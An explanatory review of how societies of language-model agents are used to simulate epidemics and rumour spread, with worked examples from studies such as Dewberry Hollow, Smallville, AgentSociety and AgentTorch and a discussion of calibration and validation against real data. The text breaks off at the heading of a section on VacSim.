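# Simulating epidemics and information spread with societies of language-model agents, and checking the results against real data

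## How a society of language-model agents is built, and what "matching reality" can mean

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals, called agents, follow decision rules and interact, and their behaviour produces patterns in the group. The method entered social science in the early 1970s with Thomas Schelling's models of segregation, and epidemiologists used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to compare vaccination plans. Traditionally, a programmer writes the rules by hand, such as staying at home if more than a certain number of neighbours are ill. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make some of these decisions. They describe a person in a prompt, add what that person has seen and heard, and ask the model what the person does next. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative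 Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, call such a simulation a generative agent-based model.

Societies of language-model agents range from small invented towns, such as Smallville, which has 25 agents, and Dewberry Hollow, where an epidemic spreads, to a simulated New York City of 8.4 million. Their builders hope to watch how an outbreak or a rumour spreads, and to test policies on it, without waiting for a real one. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how closely the simulated events resemble real ones, and "resemble" can mean several different things.

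### The update rule

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, write the core of any agent-based model as one equation:

sᵢ(t+1) = f( sᵢ(t), messages mᵢⱼ(t) from neighbours j, e(t), θ )

Here sᵢ(t) is the state of agent i at time t, which may include age, sex and whether the agent has the disease. The message mᵢⱼ(t) is whatever reaches agent i from neighbour j, which could be a virus or a post depending on the simulation. The environment e(t) holds what all agents share, such as a lockdown or the current case count, and has its own update rule. The parameters θ, such as the infectivity of the virus, stay fixed for the whole run. The modeller picks a starting state, applies the rules repeatedly, and adds up the quantity of interest at each step, such as the number of infected agents. The rules normally include random draws, so two runs from the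 same start will differ.

The language model enters as one more ingredient of f:

sᵢ(t+1) = f( sᵢ(t), messages, e(t), θ, ℓ(· | sᵢ(t), e(t), θ) )

The new term ℓ is the language model's output given a prompt describing the agent's state and surroundings. Chopra and colleagues restrict this output to yes or no and treat it as a coin toss with an unknown probability p of yes. The modeller can estimate p by asking the same question many times and taking the share of yes answers. The rest of f is still ordinary code.

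### One simulated day

*The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) shows the loop in a simple form. Its epidemic simulation is modeled on an "epigame" at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad, in which an imaginary disease spread between participants' phones over Bluetooth. Before the first day, the researchers give each agent a persona, a description that goes into its prompt. The personas are based on participants' survey answers about how likely and serious they thought infection was, and what they saw as the benefits and drawbacks of protecting themselves. The researchers then draw a contact network in which, as in the game, most agents have few contacts and a handful have very many, and infect 1% of the population.

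Each day begins with a prompt that lists the agent's health, how common symptoms are nearby, and the agent's points so far. The language model's only task is to decide whether the agent quarantines or stays active. Quarantining earns 5 points and fully protects the agent for that round. Staying active earns 10 or 15 points, depending on the agent's group, but risks infection, and an agent that dies loses all its points. The program then rewires the contacts, and Starsim, an open-source disease simulator, computes transmission hour by hour and moves infected agents through the stages of illness. The updated states go into the next day's prompts, and the loop runs for 15 days.

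Chopra and colleagues use a longer prompt in their simulation of New York. It gives the agent's gender, age, district and monthly income, the number of new cases in the neighbourhood and how that number has changed since the previous month, how long the pandemic has lasted, and the size of any stimulus payment. The model must then answer whether this person isolates at home and whether they work, and it may not answer "It is unclear". The case numbers in the prompt come from earlier rounds of the simulation, not from the historical record. This is unavoidable if the simulation is to forecast, but it carries errors forward, because too many simulated cases in one round make the agents too cautious in the next.

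Other designs add memory modules, which store events and retrieve them for later prompts, and planning modules, which let an agent act on a plan that the language model wrote earlier (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*). Designers write the agents' personas by hand, generate them with a language model, or derive them from existing data (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*).

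What happens after the decision is arithmetic. In the New York simulation the chance that agent i catches the disease in one step is

pᵢ = 1 − exp( −β Sᵢ × (infectious neighbours) / (all neighbours) )

where Sᵢ is the agent's susceptibility and β the effective contact rate. Take β = 0.5, Sᵢ = 1 and ten neighbours, two of them infectious. The chance of infection is 1 − exp(−0.1), about 9.5%. If one of the infectious neighbours answers "yes" to the question about isolating, that neighbour drops out of the count and the chance falls to about 4.9%. The language model has influenced the epidemic only by changing who is in the sum.

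In epidemic simulations, people code the disease by hand, and usually only the agents' behaviour comes from the language model. In social media simulations, hand-written code likewise determines which posts reach which agents and in what order, while the language model writes the posts and chooses whether to pass them on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) identifies how much to delegate to the language model as a central design question of the field. This choice also limits what a result can show. A standard disease model with a sufficiently contagious virus produces a rise, a peak and a decline even if every agent ignores the outbreak, so a realistic-looking epidemic curve may not depend on the language model at all.

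### SIR, SEIR and R0

The hand-coded disease usually belongs to a family of models that goes back to Kermack and McKendrick in the 1920s. The simplest, SIR, sorts a population of N people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

New infections occur in proportion to encounters between susceptible and infectious people, and infectious people recover at rate γ, so illness lasts 1/γ days on average. SEIR adds an exposed state (E) for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. In an agent-based version, each agent is in one of these states and can catch the disease only from its own contacts.

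The transmission rate β is itself a product. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, write it as the number of contacts a person has per day times the chance of transmission per contact. Multiplying by the length of the infectious period gives the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible:

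R0 = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × infectious days

Someone who meets 10 people a day, has a 5% chance of infecting each, and stays infectious for 10 days causes an average of 10 × 0.05 × 10 = 5 new cases. An epidemic can grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Breban and Vardavas (2026) point out in *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology* that R0 depends on how much people ordinarily mix as well as on the virus, and that it is defined for the time before anyone adapts to the outbreak. Press coverage during COVID-19 sometimes treated it as a property of the virus alone. Once people start adapting, the relevant quantity is the *effective* reproduction number, which falls when immunity builds up and when people cut their contacts. If the person in the example halves their daily contacts to 5, the number drops from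 5 to 2.5 although the virus is the same. Agents that quarantine lower it in the same way, by reducing their contacts.

### Two models of spread through a network

Researchers have long used two other hand-written rules to model how rumours, products and posts spread. Both start with "seed" individuals who are already active, meaning they have adopted or shared something. Both then proceed in steps, and anyone who becomes active stays active.

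*Stability of Influence Maximization* (2015) describes the independent cascade model. When a person u becomes active at one step, u gets one chance at the next step to activate each inactive neighbour v, and succeeds with probability p(u,v). The process ends when nobody new becomes active in a step. This is close to an epidemic in which each infected person is infectious for exactly one step.

In the linear threshold model, which goes back to Granovetter's 1978 work, every connection has a weight and every person has a threshold between 0 and 1, commonly drawn at random. A person becomes active once the weights of their connections to active neighbours add up to the threshold.

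Suppose three of your friends share a rumour, one after another, and each connection has a probability (in independent cascade) or weight (in linear threshold) of 0.2. Under independent cascade, the chance that you have shared it too is 20% after the first friend, 36% after the second and 49% after the third, because each friend can persuade you only if the earlier ones failed. Under linear threshold, with your threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chances are 20%, 40% and 60%. If your threshold is 0.5, you share the rumour only after the third friend does, when the combined weight reaches 0.6.

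Kempe and colleagues set out both models in 2003 while studying which seeds produce the widest spread, and *Online Learning and Optimization Under a New Linear-Threshold Model with Negative Influence* (2019) reports that later work on that problem has used them almost exclusively. Wide use does not make them accurate, and *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019) favors a variant of independent cascade, in which people keep trying after a failed attempt, as a better approximation of real spread. In their basic form, neither model includes the text of the message. Language-model agents might add this, since they read a post before reposting it. The two older models remain useful as baselines that a simulation has to beat to justify its added complexity.

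### Why modellers wanted language models

People change their behaviour during epidemics, and a model that leaves this out makes systematic errors. Pant and colleagues fitted a model with constant transmission to deaths from the first COVID-19 wave in 20 US locations, and compared it with three versions in which transmission falls as deaths rise. The constant version gave a lower estimate of R0 in all 20 locations but predicted more infections in total. This is because, with constant transmission, an epidemic can decline only when susceptible people run short. Fitting the model to a decline therefore implies that a large part of the population has already been infected, even when the decline came from caution.

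The model therefore has to include behaviour, but it is hard to know in what form. The three versions multiply baseline transmission by exp(−ζd), by 1/(1+ζd), or by the product of both, where d is the current number of deaths per day and ζ is the strength of the public's reaction. With ζ = 0.05 and 50 deaths a day, the first formula leaves 8% of baseline transmission, the second 29% and the third 2%. Fitting ζ separately for each formula narrows such gaps, but the right value can't be looked up because, according to Pant and colleagues, no one measures ζ directly. Each formula fitted better than constant transmission in at least 18 of the 20 locations, which is good evidence that people reacted but rather weak evidence about the form their reaction took.

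The wider literature has the same difficulty. *A behaviour and disease transmission model* argues that many epidemic models either leave behaviour out or include behaviour that no theory from the behavioural sciences supports. A review of 42 papers, *Infection prevention behaviour and infectious disease modelling*, found approaches so varied that it could draw no firm conclusion about best practice. Larooij and Törnberg recount that critics had long accused agent-based modellers in social science of reducing people to a string of if-then statements chosen by intuition.

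A language model's training text contains an enormous amount of human talk about illness, work, money and gossip, and the model can respond to circumstances for which nobody wrote a rule. But using one instead of an arbitrary formula still requires assuming that the training text contains the right information about how people behave and that the prompt draws it out. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that this is generally so, because language models often exaggerate stereotypes when they impersonate members of a group, and nobody can readily trace why a given prompt produced a given answer. Another way to improve on an arbitrary formula is to build agents on psychological theories of learning and self-efficacy. Breban and Vardavas discuss such agents, one set of which reproduced daily mask-wearing across the 50 US states closely (R² = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit) and social distancing only moderately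 (0.62).

### Levels of match

Claims that a simulation "reproduces" a phenomenon cover a wide range. It helps to arrange them from weak to strong.

| Level of match | What has to agree with reality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible behaviour | Single actions and remarks look human to a judge | An agent with a cough stays home and gives a sensible reason |
| Stylised facts | A broad regularity appears | Infections come in repeated waves; a few accounts draw most attention |
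| Distributions | The whole spread of values agrees | Small, medium and huge repost cascades occur in the observed proportions |
| Fitted trajectories | After tuning, a simulated curve follows the recorded one | Weekly cases over one winter |
| Held-out forecasts | The curve also follows data that played no part in the tuning | Weekly cases over the next four months |
| Effects of interventions | A change in conditions has the effect it has among people | Closing schools cuts infections by the measured amount |

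Matching reality at the lower levels is weak evidence for a model because too many wrong models can do it. An agent-based model demonstrates what Epstein (1999) calls *generative sufficiency*, meaning that its rules are enough to produce a pattern, but other rules may produce the same pattern. Tuning makes the problem worse because adjustable parameters make a model easier to fit even when its rules are wrong. Larooij and Törnberg illustrate this with von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four parameters.

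Held-out data guard against this kind of flexibility, but language models add a problem that older simulations didn't have. Even if a modeller keeps the winter of 2021 out of the calibration, the language model's training data may well include accounts of that winter, so a good "forecast" can be partly recall.

Interventions come last because even a genuine forecast can rest on the wrong causes. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) uses the example of a barometer, which helps predict the weather but does not cause it. Forcing the needle to "fair" will not stop the rain. Anyone who uses a simulation to predict the effects of a new policy assumes that the parts the policy changes are responsible for the outcome in real life. Researchers can test that assumption directly where they can compare simulated and measured effects, but for an untried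 policy they need independent evidence about the mechanism.

The order is a rule of thumb, and a simulation can do well on the upper rows of the table and badly on the lower ones. It applies both to individual agents and to the society they form. Zhao and colleagues find that researchers often confuse these two levels, presenting evidence that an agent remembers facts or talks convincingly as if it supported a claim about polarisation across a whole platform. Individually realistic agents can still produce the wrong epidemic if, for example, the contact network is wrong.

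### Verification, calibration and validation

Three similar-sounding terms for checking a simulation refer to different tasks. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) defines it as ensuring that the computer program and its implementation are correct. With language-model agents, this includes routine but consequential details, such as whether the code reads "Yes." as a decision to isolate or whether a post reaches the followers it should. Larooij and Törnberg note that some findings of earlier agent-based models turned out to be the result of software bugs.

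Calibration means adjusting the free parameters until the output agrees with real data. In the update rule, this means searching for a θ, such as an effective contact rate, that makes simulated cases track recorded ones. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) points out that calibration assumes the model's structure is adequate, but the structure can't be judged without first choosing some parameter values. Language models make this circular problem worse because the wording of prompts, the personas, the memory and the choice of model can all alter behaviour. When such a simulation fits badly, it is hard to tell whether better settings would fix it or the design is at fault.

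Finally, validation checks whether the model is accurate enough for its intended use. According to Sargent, a model can be valid for one question or set of conditions and invalid for another, and its developers should state the accuracy they require before they build it or very early on. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a standard for individual behaviour: a strong match is within 20% of the human value, a moderate one is within 50%, and a weak one only has the right direction. If people score 2.0 on some measure, agents that score 1.7 match strongly and agents that score 0.3 match only weakly, though it would be true in both cases that the agents "show the effect".

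A well-calibrated model therefore still needs to be validated. One common method, which Sargent calls historical data validation, is to build the model on part of the record and test it on the rest. He also distinguishes the builder's risk of rejecting a valid model, which makes extra work for the builder, from the user's risk of accepting an invalid one. Sargent holds that the user's risk must be kept small, since the user will act on the results.

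## Demonstration runs judged by their resemblance to known patterns

The simplest way to assess a simulated society is to run it and check whether the outcome resembles known patterns. Most early studies compared their results with what is generally known about epidemics or gossip, for instance that outbreaks often come in waves, rather than with any particular recorded outbreak. On the scale of matches set out above, such a comparison can establish no more than plausible behaviour or a stylised fact.

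*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of epidemics simulated with language-model agents. It used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. That model is long out of date, and a current one might answer the same prompts differently, so the study's numbers are now of historical interest. Its reasoning from the runs to real epidemics is less dated, because later studies still rely on it.

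### Dewberry Hollow

*Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) describes a simulated town, Dewberry Hollow, with 100 agents aged 18 to 64. Each agent has a common American name, an office job and five personality traits, and a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the positive or negative version of each trait. Two agents start infected with a virus called Catasat. The researchers invented the names of the town and the virus to avoid any biases the language model might have about real places and diseases.

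Every simulated day, the program sends the model one prompt per agent with the question of whether this person should stay at home all day, and why. Agents who stay home meet nobody, while those who go out meet five others each. Each meeting between an infected and a susceptible agent passes on the virus with probability 0.1. Infected agents feel normal for the first two days, though they are already infectious. They have a light cough on day three, a fever and a cough on days four and five, and a light cough again on day six, after which they are immune. The agents have no memory of earlier days, because memory would have made the runs too expensive.

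These settings fix the basic reproduction number:

R0 = 5 contacts × 0.1 × 6 days = 3

For an SIR epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

The exponential is the chance of escaping infection throughout the outbreak, and it shrinks as more people fall ill. With R0 = 3, the solution is z ≈ 0.94, since exp(−3 × 0.94) is about 0.06. If the town's 100 residents ignore the virus, about 94 of them should therefore be infected.

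Williams and colleagues ran the town ten times under each of three conditions. In the base condition, the prompt contained nothing about illness. Cases rose and fell in a single bell-shaped curve until almost everyone had been infected, as the equation predicts. In the self-health condition, agents learned of their own symptoms. Many stayed home when they felt ill, and the peak was lower. In the full-feedback condition, agents also read in the newspaper what percentage of the town had newly fallen ill. Total cases and the peak both fell, and the epidemic lasted about twice as long. Some of these runs had one wave, and others had several of different sizes.

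Total cases fall because temporary caution reduces the number of infections that occur after the outbreak stops growing. With R0 = 3 and normal mixing, growth stops once two thirds of the population are immune, because each case then infects only 3 × 1/3 = 1 other person. Without caution, so many people are infectious at that moment that total infections reach 94% of the population. Temporary caution can spare at most the difference, about 27% of the population, unless the virus happens to die out early.

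In a town of 100, a second wave may consist of only a handful of agents, which is hard to tell from chance. The runs with 1,000 agents are more informative. In these, the researchers also varied the virus and the number of contacts to give an R0 of 2 (4 × 0.0833 × 6), 2.5 (5 × 0.0833 × 6) or 3. The main results show one wave at an R0 of 3 and several waves at 2 and 2.5, and seven further runs looked similar. Each run took about 80 hours and cost about $20.

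### How a newspaper produces waves

The newspaper figure includes only agents on the fourth day of their infection, so the town's agents are always reacting to infections that began days earlier.

1. Newly infected agents feel normal, go to work and infect others.
2. On their fourth day they enter the newspaper figure, which everybody reads the next morning. With R0 = 3 and no caution, new infections grow by about 45% a day at the start of the outbreak. They have therefore more than quadrupled in the four days before the figure catches up.
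3. Agents read the figure and many stay home. New infections fall, but the figure keeps rising for a few days, because it still counts people who caught the virus before the town reacted. The caution therefore outlasts the danger that set it off.
4. The figure eventually drops and agents return to work. If enough of them are still susceptible and a few are still infectious, cases climb again.
5. Each wave leaves fewer susceptible agents, until there are too few for another.

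The agents' stated reasons fit this account. An agent called Carol stayed home with a light cough on a day when the newspaper reported 0.7% new infections. On another day she went to work because the figure was relatively low and she needed the money. This account may also explain why a more contagious virus produced fewer waves. At R0 = 3 the virus probably spread through much of the town before the news led enough agents to stay home, while at lower values the agents' caution ended the first wave when many of them were still susceptible.

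### What moved the agents

Williams and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to about 67,000 decisions made by 1,000 agents over 68 days, to estimate how much each circumstance multiplies the odds of staying home. A light cough multiplies the odds by about 220 (e^5.40, where 5.40 is the coefficient), and a fever with a cough multiplies them by about 140 (a coefficient of 4.94). Adding the newspaper's town-wide figure to a regression on symptoms alone raised the pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, from 0.12 to 0.41.

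Some of the agents' behavior looks less human than the town's epidemic curve. In all four versions of the regression, agents were slightly more likely to stay home with a light cough than with a fever. The researchers write that elderly agents were more likely to stay home, but the coefficient for age is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01, and no agent was older than 64. Neither oddity is visible in the epidemic curve, which is one reason a familiar-looking curve is weak evidence that individual agents behave realistically.

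The effect of the news is not a straight line. If x is the percentage of the town newly ill, the news adds 3.97x − 0.65x² to the log odds of staying home. The regression table gives no unit for x, but the prompts use percentages, and on that reading the formula works out like this:

| Newly ill, in the newspaper | Added to the log odds | Odds of staying home multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.82 | 6 |
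| 1% | 3.32 | 28 |
| 3% | 6.06 | 430 |
| 5% | 3.60 | 37 |
| 7% | −4.06 | 0.02 |

Caution peaks at 3.97 / (2 × 0.65), or about 3% newly ill in a day. Beyond that, the formula makes agents more willing to go out as the outbreak gets worse, and at 7% they are more willing than if there were no cases. The agents' response probably levels off instead, because worse news can't add much once nearly everyone who can be frightened is at home. A parabola can't level off, so it bends back down. Williams and colleagues interpret the negative term as a diminishing response. The formula is then a fair summary for mild outbreaks, but in a simulation of a severe one it would send agents back to the office as the outbreak worsened.

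### Other ways to get the same waves

The runs demonstrate what Epstein calls generative sufficiency, meaning that the agents' behaviour, together with the simulated virus and newspaper, is enough to produce waves. Many other mechanisms can also produce waves.

A one-line rule can produce two waves of infection, even when the simulated people have no personalities, jobs or reasons for what they do. In one example, a virus with R0 = 2 spreads among 1,000 people, and cases are counted in rounds, each lasting the time from one infection to the next. Everyone cuts their contacts by three quarters whenever the latest published count, which is one round old, is above 25. If the first round has 10 new cases, the counts by round are 10, 20, 39, 73, 31, 13, 5, 8, 13, 20, 31, 46 and 16.

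Not every feedback rule produces repeated waves. In *Oscillations in epidemic models with spread of awareness* (2016), people become aware of a disease, take precautions, and forget about it over time, but the simplest version of the model cannot sustain oscillations. The waves in Dewberry Hollow therefore depend on details of how the feedback operates, though late news is only one of the details that can produce them. *Saddle-node bifurcation of limit cycles in an epidemic model* (2022) attributes repeated waves to awareness that wears off after a long stretch of precautions and few cases. The agents in Dewberry Hollow could not tire of precautions in this way, since they remember nothing from one day to the next.

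Epidemic waves can occur without a change in behaviour. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) compares a model that includes awareness and fatigue to the same model without awareness. Waves appear in both because births keep supplying new susceptible people. Awareness makes the waves die down more slowly and reduces the long-run share of infected people from 5.8% to 1.6%. New variants, the seasons and changing government rules also contributed to the waves of COVID-19, and Dewberry Hollow has none of these.

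Williams and colleagues have a reply to part of this criticism. In a hand-written model, the modeller can pick a rule because it produces waves, so the waves are no surprise. Williams and colleagues imposed no decision rule, and their agents' decisions to stay home when cases rose came from the language model's general knowledge. This is a real advantage, because it makes the result less circular than one produced by the one-line rule above.

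The reply is only partly convincing, because the researchers still decided what the agents would hear and what they could do about it. They included an office job in every prompt to give agents a reason to leave home. In the full-feedback prompt, they also told agents that scientists were warning of a potential epidemic and that nobody knew how deadly the virus was. Agents could only choose whether to stay in or go out, and the case figure was the only news that changed from day to day. Williams and Hosseinichimeh later found that some changes of wording alter how often agents go out.

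The wording of the prompt is also a problem, because asking whether the agent *should* stay at home is a request for advice. A chatbot trained to be helpful will tend to recommend the sensible choice, but people with a light cough and rent to pay often don't make it. Even if no modeller wrote the rule, it may describe what people think one ought to do in an epidemic better than what they actually do.

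Without memory, each agent is in effect a function that turns a handful of inputs into a probability of staying home. Williams and colleagues found that the share of agents going out fell roughly exponentially as reported cases rose. One of the hand-written formulas that Pant and colleagues fitted to COVID-19 deaths has the same shape. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) obtains the flattened curve and the waves from a fitted formula. The language model may still be useful as the source of the formula, but researchers would then need to check whether people respond to case news with that strength and delay, which a curve with several humps cannot show.

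### Gossip in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated the spread of gossip in roughly the way the Dewberry Hollow study simulated an epidemic, also with GPT-3.5. Its 25 agents move around a map of a simulated town, Smallville, notice one another and talk. Each agent starts with a paragraph about its job and relationships, and has a memory module that retrieves recent, important and relevant memories whenever the agent has to act.

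The researchers planted two pieces of news, each with a single agent: Sam Moore was running for mayor, and the café owner Isabella Rodriguez wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, they asked every agent about both and checked each "yes" against the agent's stored memories to confirm that the agent had heard the news in conversation. Counting Sam and Isabella, 8 of the 25 agents knew of the candidacy (32%) and 13 knew of the party (52%). The share of the 300 possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

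Fewer agents attended the party than knew about it. Of the 12 invited, five came. Three others cited conflicts, such as a painter busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had made no plan to go, as often happens with real parties.

One hundred human participants watched replays of an agent's life and ranked sets of interview answers by how believable they were. They preferred the full agents' answers to those of agents with parts of their memory disabled, and also to answers that paid crowdworkers had written in character. This is good evidence that individual agents behaved plausibly. The participants did not assess the spread of news, which was not compared with human data either. It is hard to say what a suitable comparison would be, since nobody knows how many of 25 villagers would hear about a party within two days. An independent cascade with a suitable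 probability could also reach 13 agents. The run did show that agents could remember an invitation, mention it to others and act on it without a programmer scripting those steps, which was a new finding about the software in 2023.

### A flu scare without a virus

In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned the party into an experiment. They rebuilt the town with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ran three pairs of towns. The two towns in each pair were identical until the night before the party, when the agents in one read an article about a swine flu epidemic and reflected on it before planning the next day. No virus was circulating in either town, so any difference came from the news.

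| Average per run, on the day of the party | No news | Swine flu news |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the café during party hours | 7.33 | 1.33 |
| Minutes per agent in cafés, shops, the park and similar places | 113 | 30 |
| Conversations in the town | 143 | 74 |
| Agents who knew of the party | 12.67 | 10.67 |

Agents who had read the article were also less likely to start conversations, by 23 percentage points with unfamiliar agents and 11.5 with familiar ones. To check whether the agents were simply reacting to bad news, the researchers added a town whose agents read about hospitalisations from type 2 diabetes. Seven agents came to that party and the town had 148 conversations, similar to the results with no article. The check was run only once, but it is a good one because agents that withdrew at any mention of illness would have failed it.

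The attendance figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because in two of the three flu runs nobody attended the party after a single agent, Isabella, postponed it. The time spent in public places and the number of conversations are better evidence because they depend on more agents.

The researchers compared the flu towns with the towns without news. They checked the direction of the difference against a psychological theory, the "behavioural immune system", which holds that signs of infection make people avoid others. They did not compare the size of the difference with anything measured in people, so the 48% drop in conversations might be about right or several times too large. The design also ruled out meeting online, as a great many people did during COVID-19. In pilot runs some agents tried to meet over Zoom, which did not exist in Smallville, and the researchers restricted all agents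 to meeting face to face.

### AgentSociety

In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a much larger simulator, in which more than 10,000 agents have emotions, needs, jobs and friends and move around a realistic city. Their experiments used fewer agents, for example hundreds in the one on how messages spread and 1,000 in the one on a hurricane. They first published four experiments and added one on low-carbon travel in 2026.

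| Experiment | Result in the simulation | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about gun control | 39% of agents became more polarised in open discussion, and 52% when they heard only their own side. When they heard only the other side, 89% became more moderate and 11% changed sides | The three groups with one another |
| Inflammatory messages about a woman found chained in Xuzhou, China | They reached more agents than neutral messages. Suspending accounts limited them better than cutting links between accounts | The runs with one another, and earlier findings in general terms |
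| A basic income of $1,000 a month | Consumption rose and depression scores fell | The direction of the effects in a Texas experiment |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | The share of people travelling fell from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovered | Nine days of recorded trips in Columbia, South Carolina |
| Campaigns for low-carbon travel | All six campaigns reduced emissions | The same town without a campaign |

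Piao and colleagues conclude that the agreement with real-world results shows that their simulation captures human behaviour and its underlying mechanisms. This is too strong for most of the table, because a comparison between two simulated groups describes only the agents. The gun control figures are another reason for caution. In the group that heard only opposing arguments, the 89% and 11% account for every agent, so none kept its view or hardened it, which would be unusual among people who argue about gun control.

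The message experiment is the closest to the spread of rumours, and it took its story from a real event. But the comparison left out the record of how posts about that event spread, so it cannot show whether the simulated messages reached the right number of people at the right speed. The finding that suspending accounts works better than cutting links is therefore a hypothesis to test on a real platform. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends treating simulations of this kind as "hypothesis generators and pre-tests".

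Researchers can find out what drives a pattern inside the simulation. *CAMO* (2026) presents an automated method for this and tries it on AgentSociety and Smallville. In Smallville, the method changes agents' memories, their chances of meeting or the public information, and checks whether they still coordinate. This is much easier than experimenting on a real town, and it can expose a pattern that arises for a trivial reason. However, the causes it finds are causes in the software and may not operate among people.

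The hurricane experiment has the best claim to a match because it compares a simulated curve with a recorded one. Both fall around 30 August and recover in early September. However, the agents received weather updates as the storm approached, so almost any rule that reduces travel in bad weather would produce a dip at the right time, and Piao and colleagues did not run such a rule as a baseline. They also normalised the daily trips, which removes differences in the overall amount of travel. A simple rule could not so easily reproduce how far and how quickly travel falls, but they report that the simulated curve departs from the real one in these respects at the height of the storm.

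## Epidemic simulations tested against surveillance and survey data

Adjusting a simulation to one part of a historical record and comparing it with a part not used for the adjustment is a stricter test than resemblance. Three groups have tried this with records of COVID-19. Chopra and colleagues simulated infections and employment in New York City using AgentTorch, an open-source framework for very large agent-based models. Hou, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, tracked vaccine hesitancy in VacSim, a society of 100 agents. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, used language models to estimate how people in France changed their daily contacts and fed the estimates into an epidemic model, a method they named GABLE.

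| Simulation | Fitted to real data | Held out for testing | Simpler models for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTorch, New York | One infection parameter and two employment parameters | The next 16 weeks of infections and 80 weeks of unemployment | Agents with hand-written rules |
| VacSim, United States | One setting, chosen to give 45% hesitancy at the start | The later course of hesitancy | None |
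| GABLE, France | The transmission rate and a correcting factor for total hospital admissions | Admissions by age group, and total admissions up to four weeks ahead | Contacts estimated from mobility data, unchanged pre-pandemic contacts, and three statistical methods |

### AgentTorch: eight million agents from a few hundred answers

Asking a language model about each of 8.4 million agents every week would take far too long. Chopra and colleagues ask about types of people instead. Their prompt contains only a few facts about a person, with age and income in bands, so a great many agents would receive exactly the same prompt. All the agents who share a prompt form an *archetype*. For each archetype k and each action, such as isolating at home, the researchers estimate the probability of a yes from M repeated queries:

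p(k) ≈ (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_M) / M

Each ξ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The program then makes a separate random draw for every agent of that archetype, with probability p(k) of yes. If the model answers yes to two of three queries about middle-income women in their thirties in Queens, roughly two thirds of those agents isolate that week. About 400 queries are enough for one weekly decision for every agent in the city.

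The method makes it practical to simulate a large population, but its estimates are somewhat coarse. With three queries, p(k) can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one changed answer can alter the behaviour of a third of a large group. Chopra and colleagues found that using more queries improved the results with GPT-3.5, the model they mainly used.

They fitted three parameters to the record from December 2020 to April 2021. One was the effective contact rate β, and the other two linked the agents' willingness to work to the city's unemployment rate. They then ran the simulation forward and measured the mean squared error of its forecasts:

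| Type of agent | Number of agents | Infections | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 95 ± 20 | 24.6 ± 1.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 2,915 ± 300 | 41.1 ± 0.1 |
| Individually prompted | 300 | 4,312 ± 674 | 57.0 ± 2.5 |

Squaring the errors exaggerates the gaps. Taking square roots gives a typical error for the hand-written agents about 5.5 times that of the archetypes for infections, and 1.3 times for unemployment.

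It is less clear why the language-model agents did better. The hand-written agents follow the standard infection formula and never isolate because cases are rising. Their model includes only the caution already reflected in the Google mobility data behind the contact network. The comparison therefore shows that a model with a behavioural response beats one without, which researchers knew before they had language models. In the 20 US locations that Pant and colleagues studied, models with a one-line formula for public caution nearly always fitted better than models with constant transmission. Adding such a formula to the New York model would have given a much better baseline, because the language model might have contributed little more than the rule that people stay at home when cases rise.

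*LLM-powered reasoning in agent-based modeling* (Moon, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar hybrid for Salt Lake County, Utah. For September 2020 to February 2022, the hybrid came closer to the observed peak and size of the epidemic than the paper's agent-based model alone. The same doubt applies to this improvement unless the simpler model also let people react to the outbreak.

The comparison with the 300 individually prompted agents can't show that individual prompting produces worse agents, because the two versions differ in population size as well as design. Chopra and colleagues allowed each method 300 queries per step, which limited the individually prompted version to 300 agents because each agent needed its own query. They then scaled the results up to the whole city, so each agent stood for 28,000 people and a single simulated infection counted as 28,000 cases. Results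 from a population this small fluctuate widely whatever its agents are like. The comparison is still a fair guide to how best to use 300 queries. A run with 300 archetype agents would have separated the effects of population size and design.

Chopra and colleagues also compared the agents' decisions about work with official figures on labour force participation in New York's five boroughs from December 2020 to March 2021. The correlation rose as the prompts included more information about the disease and stimulus payments, but it was positive in only three boroughs. If each borough's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, three or more would be positive half the time. The test also leaves out the decision to isolate, which drives the infection forecast. The evidence for the city's forecast is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the agents' behaviour.

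### VacSim: a fitted start and a chosen curve

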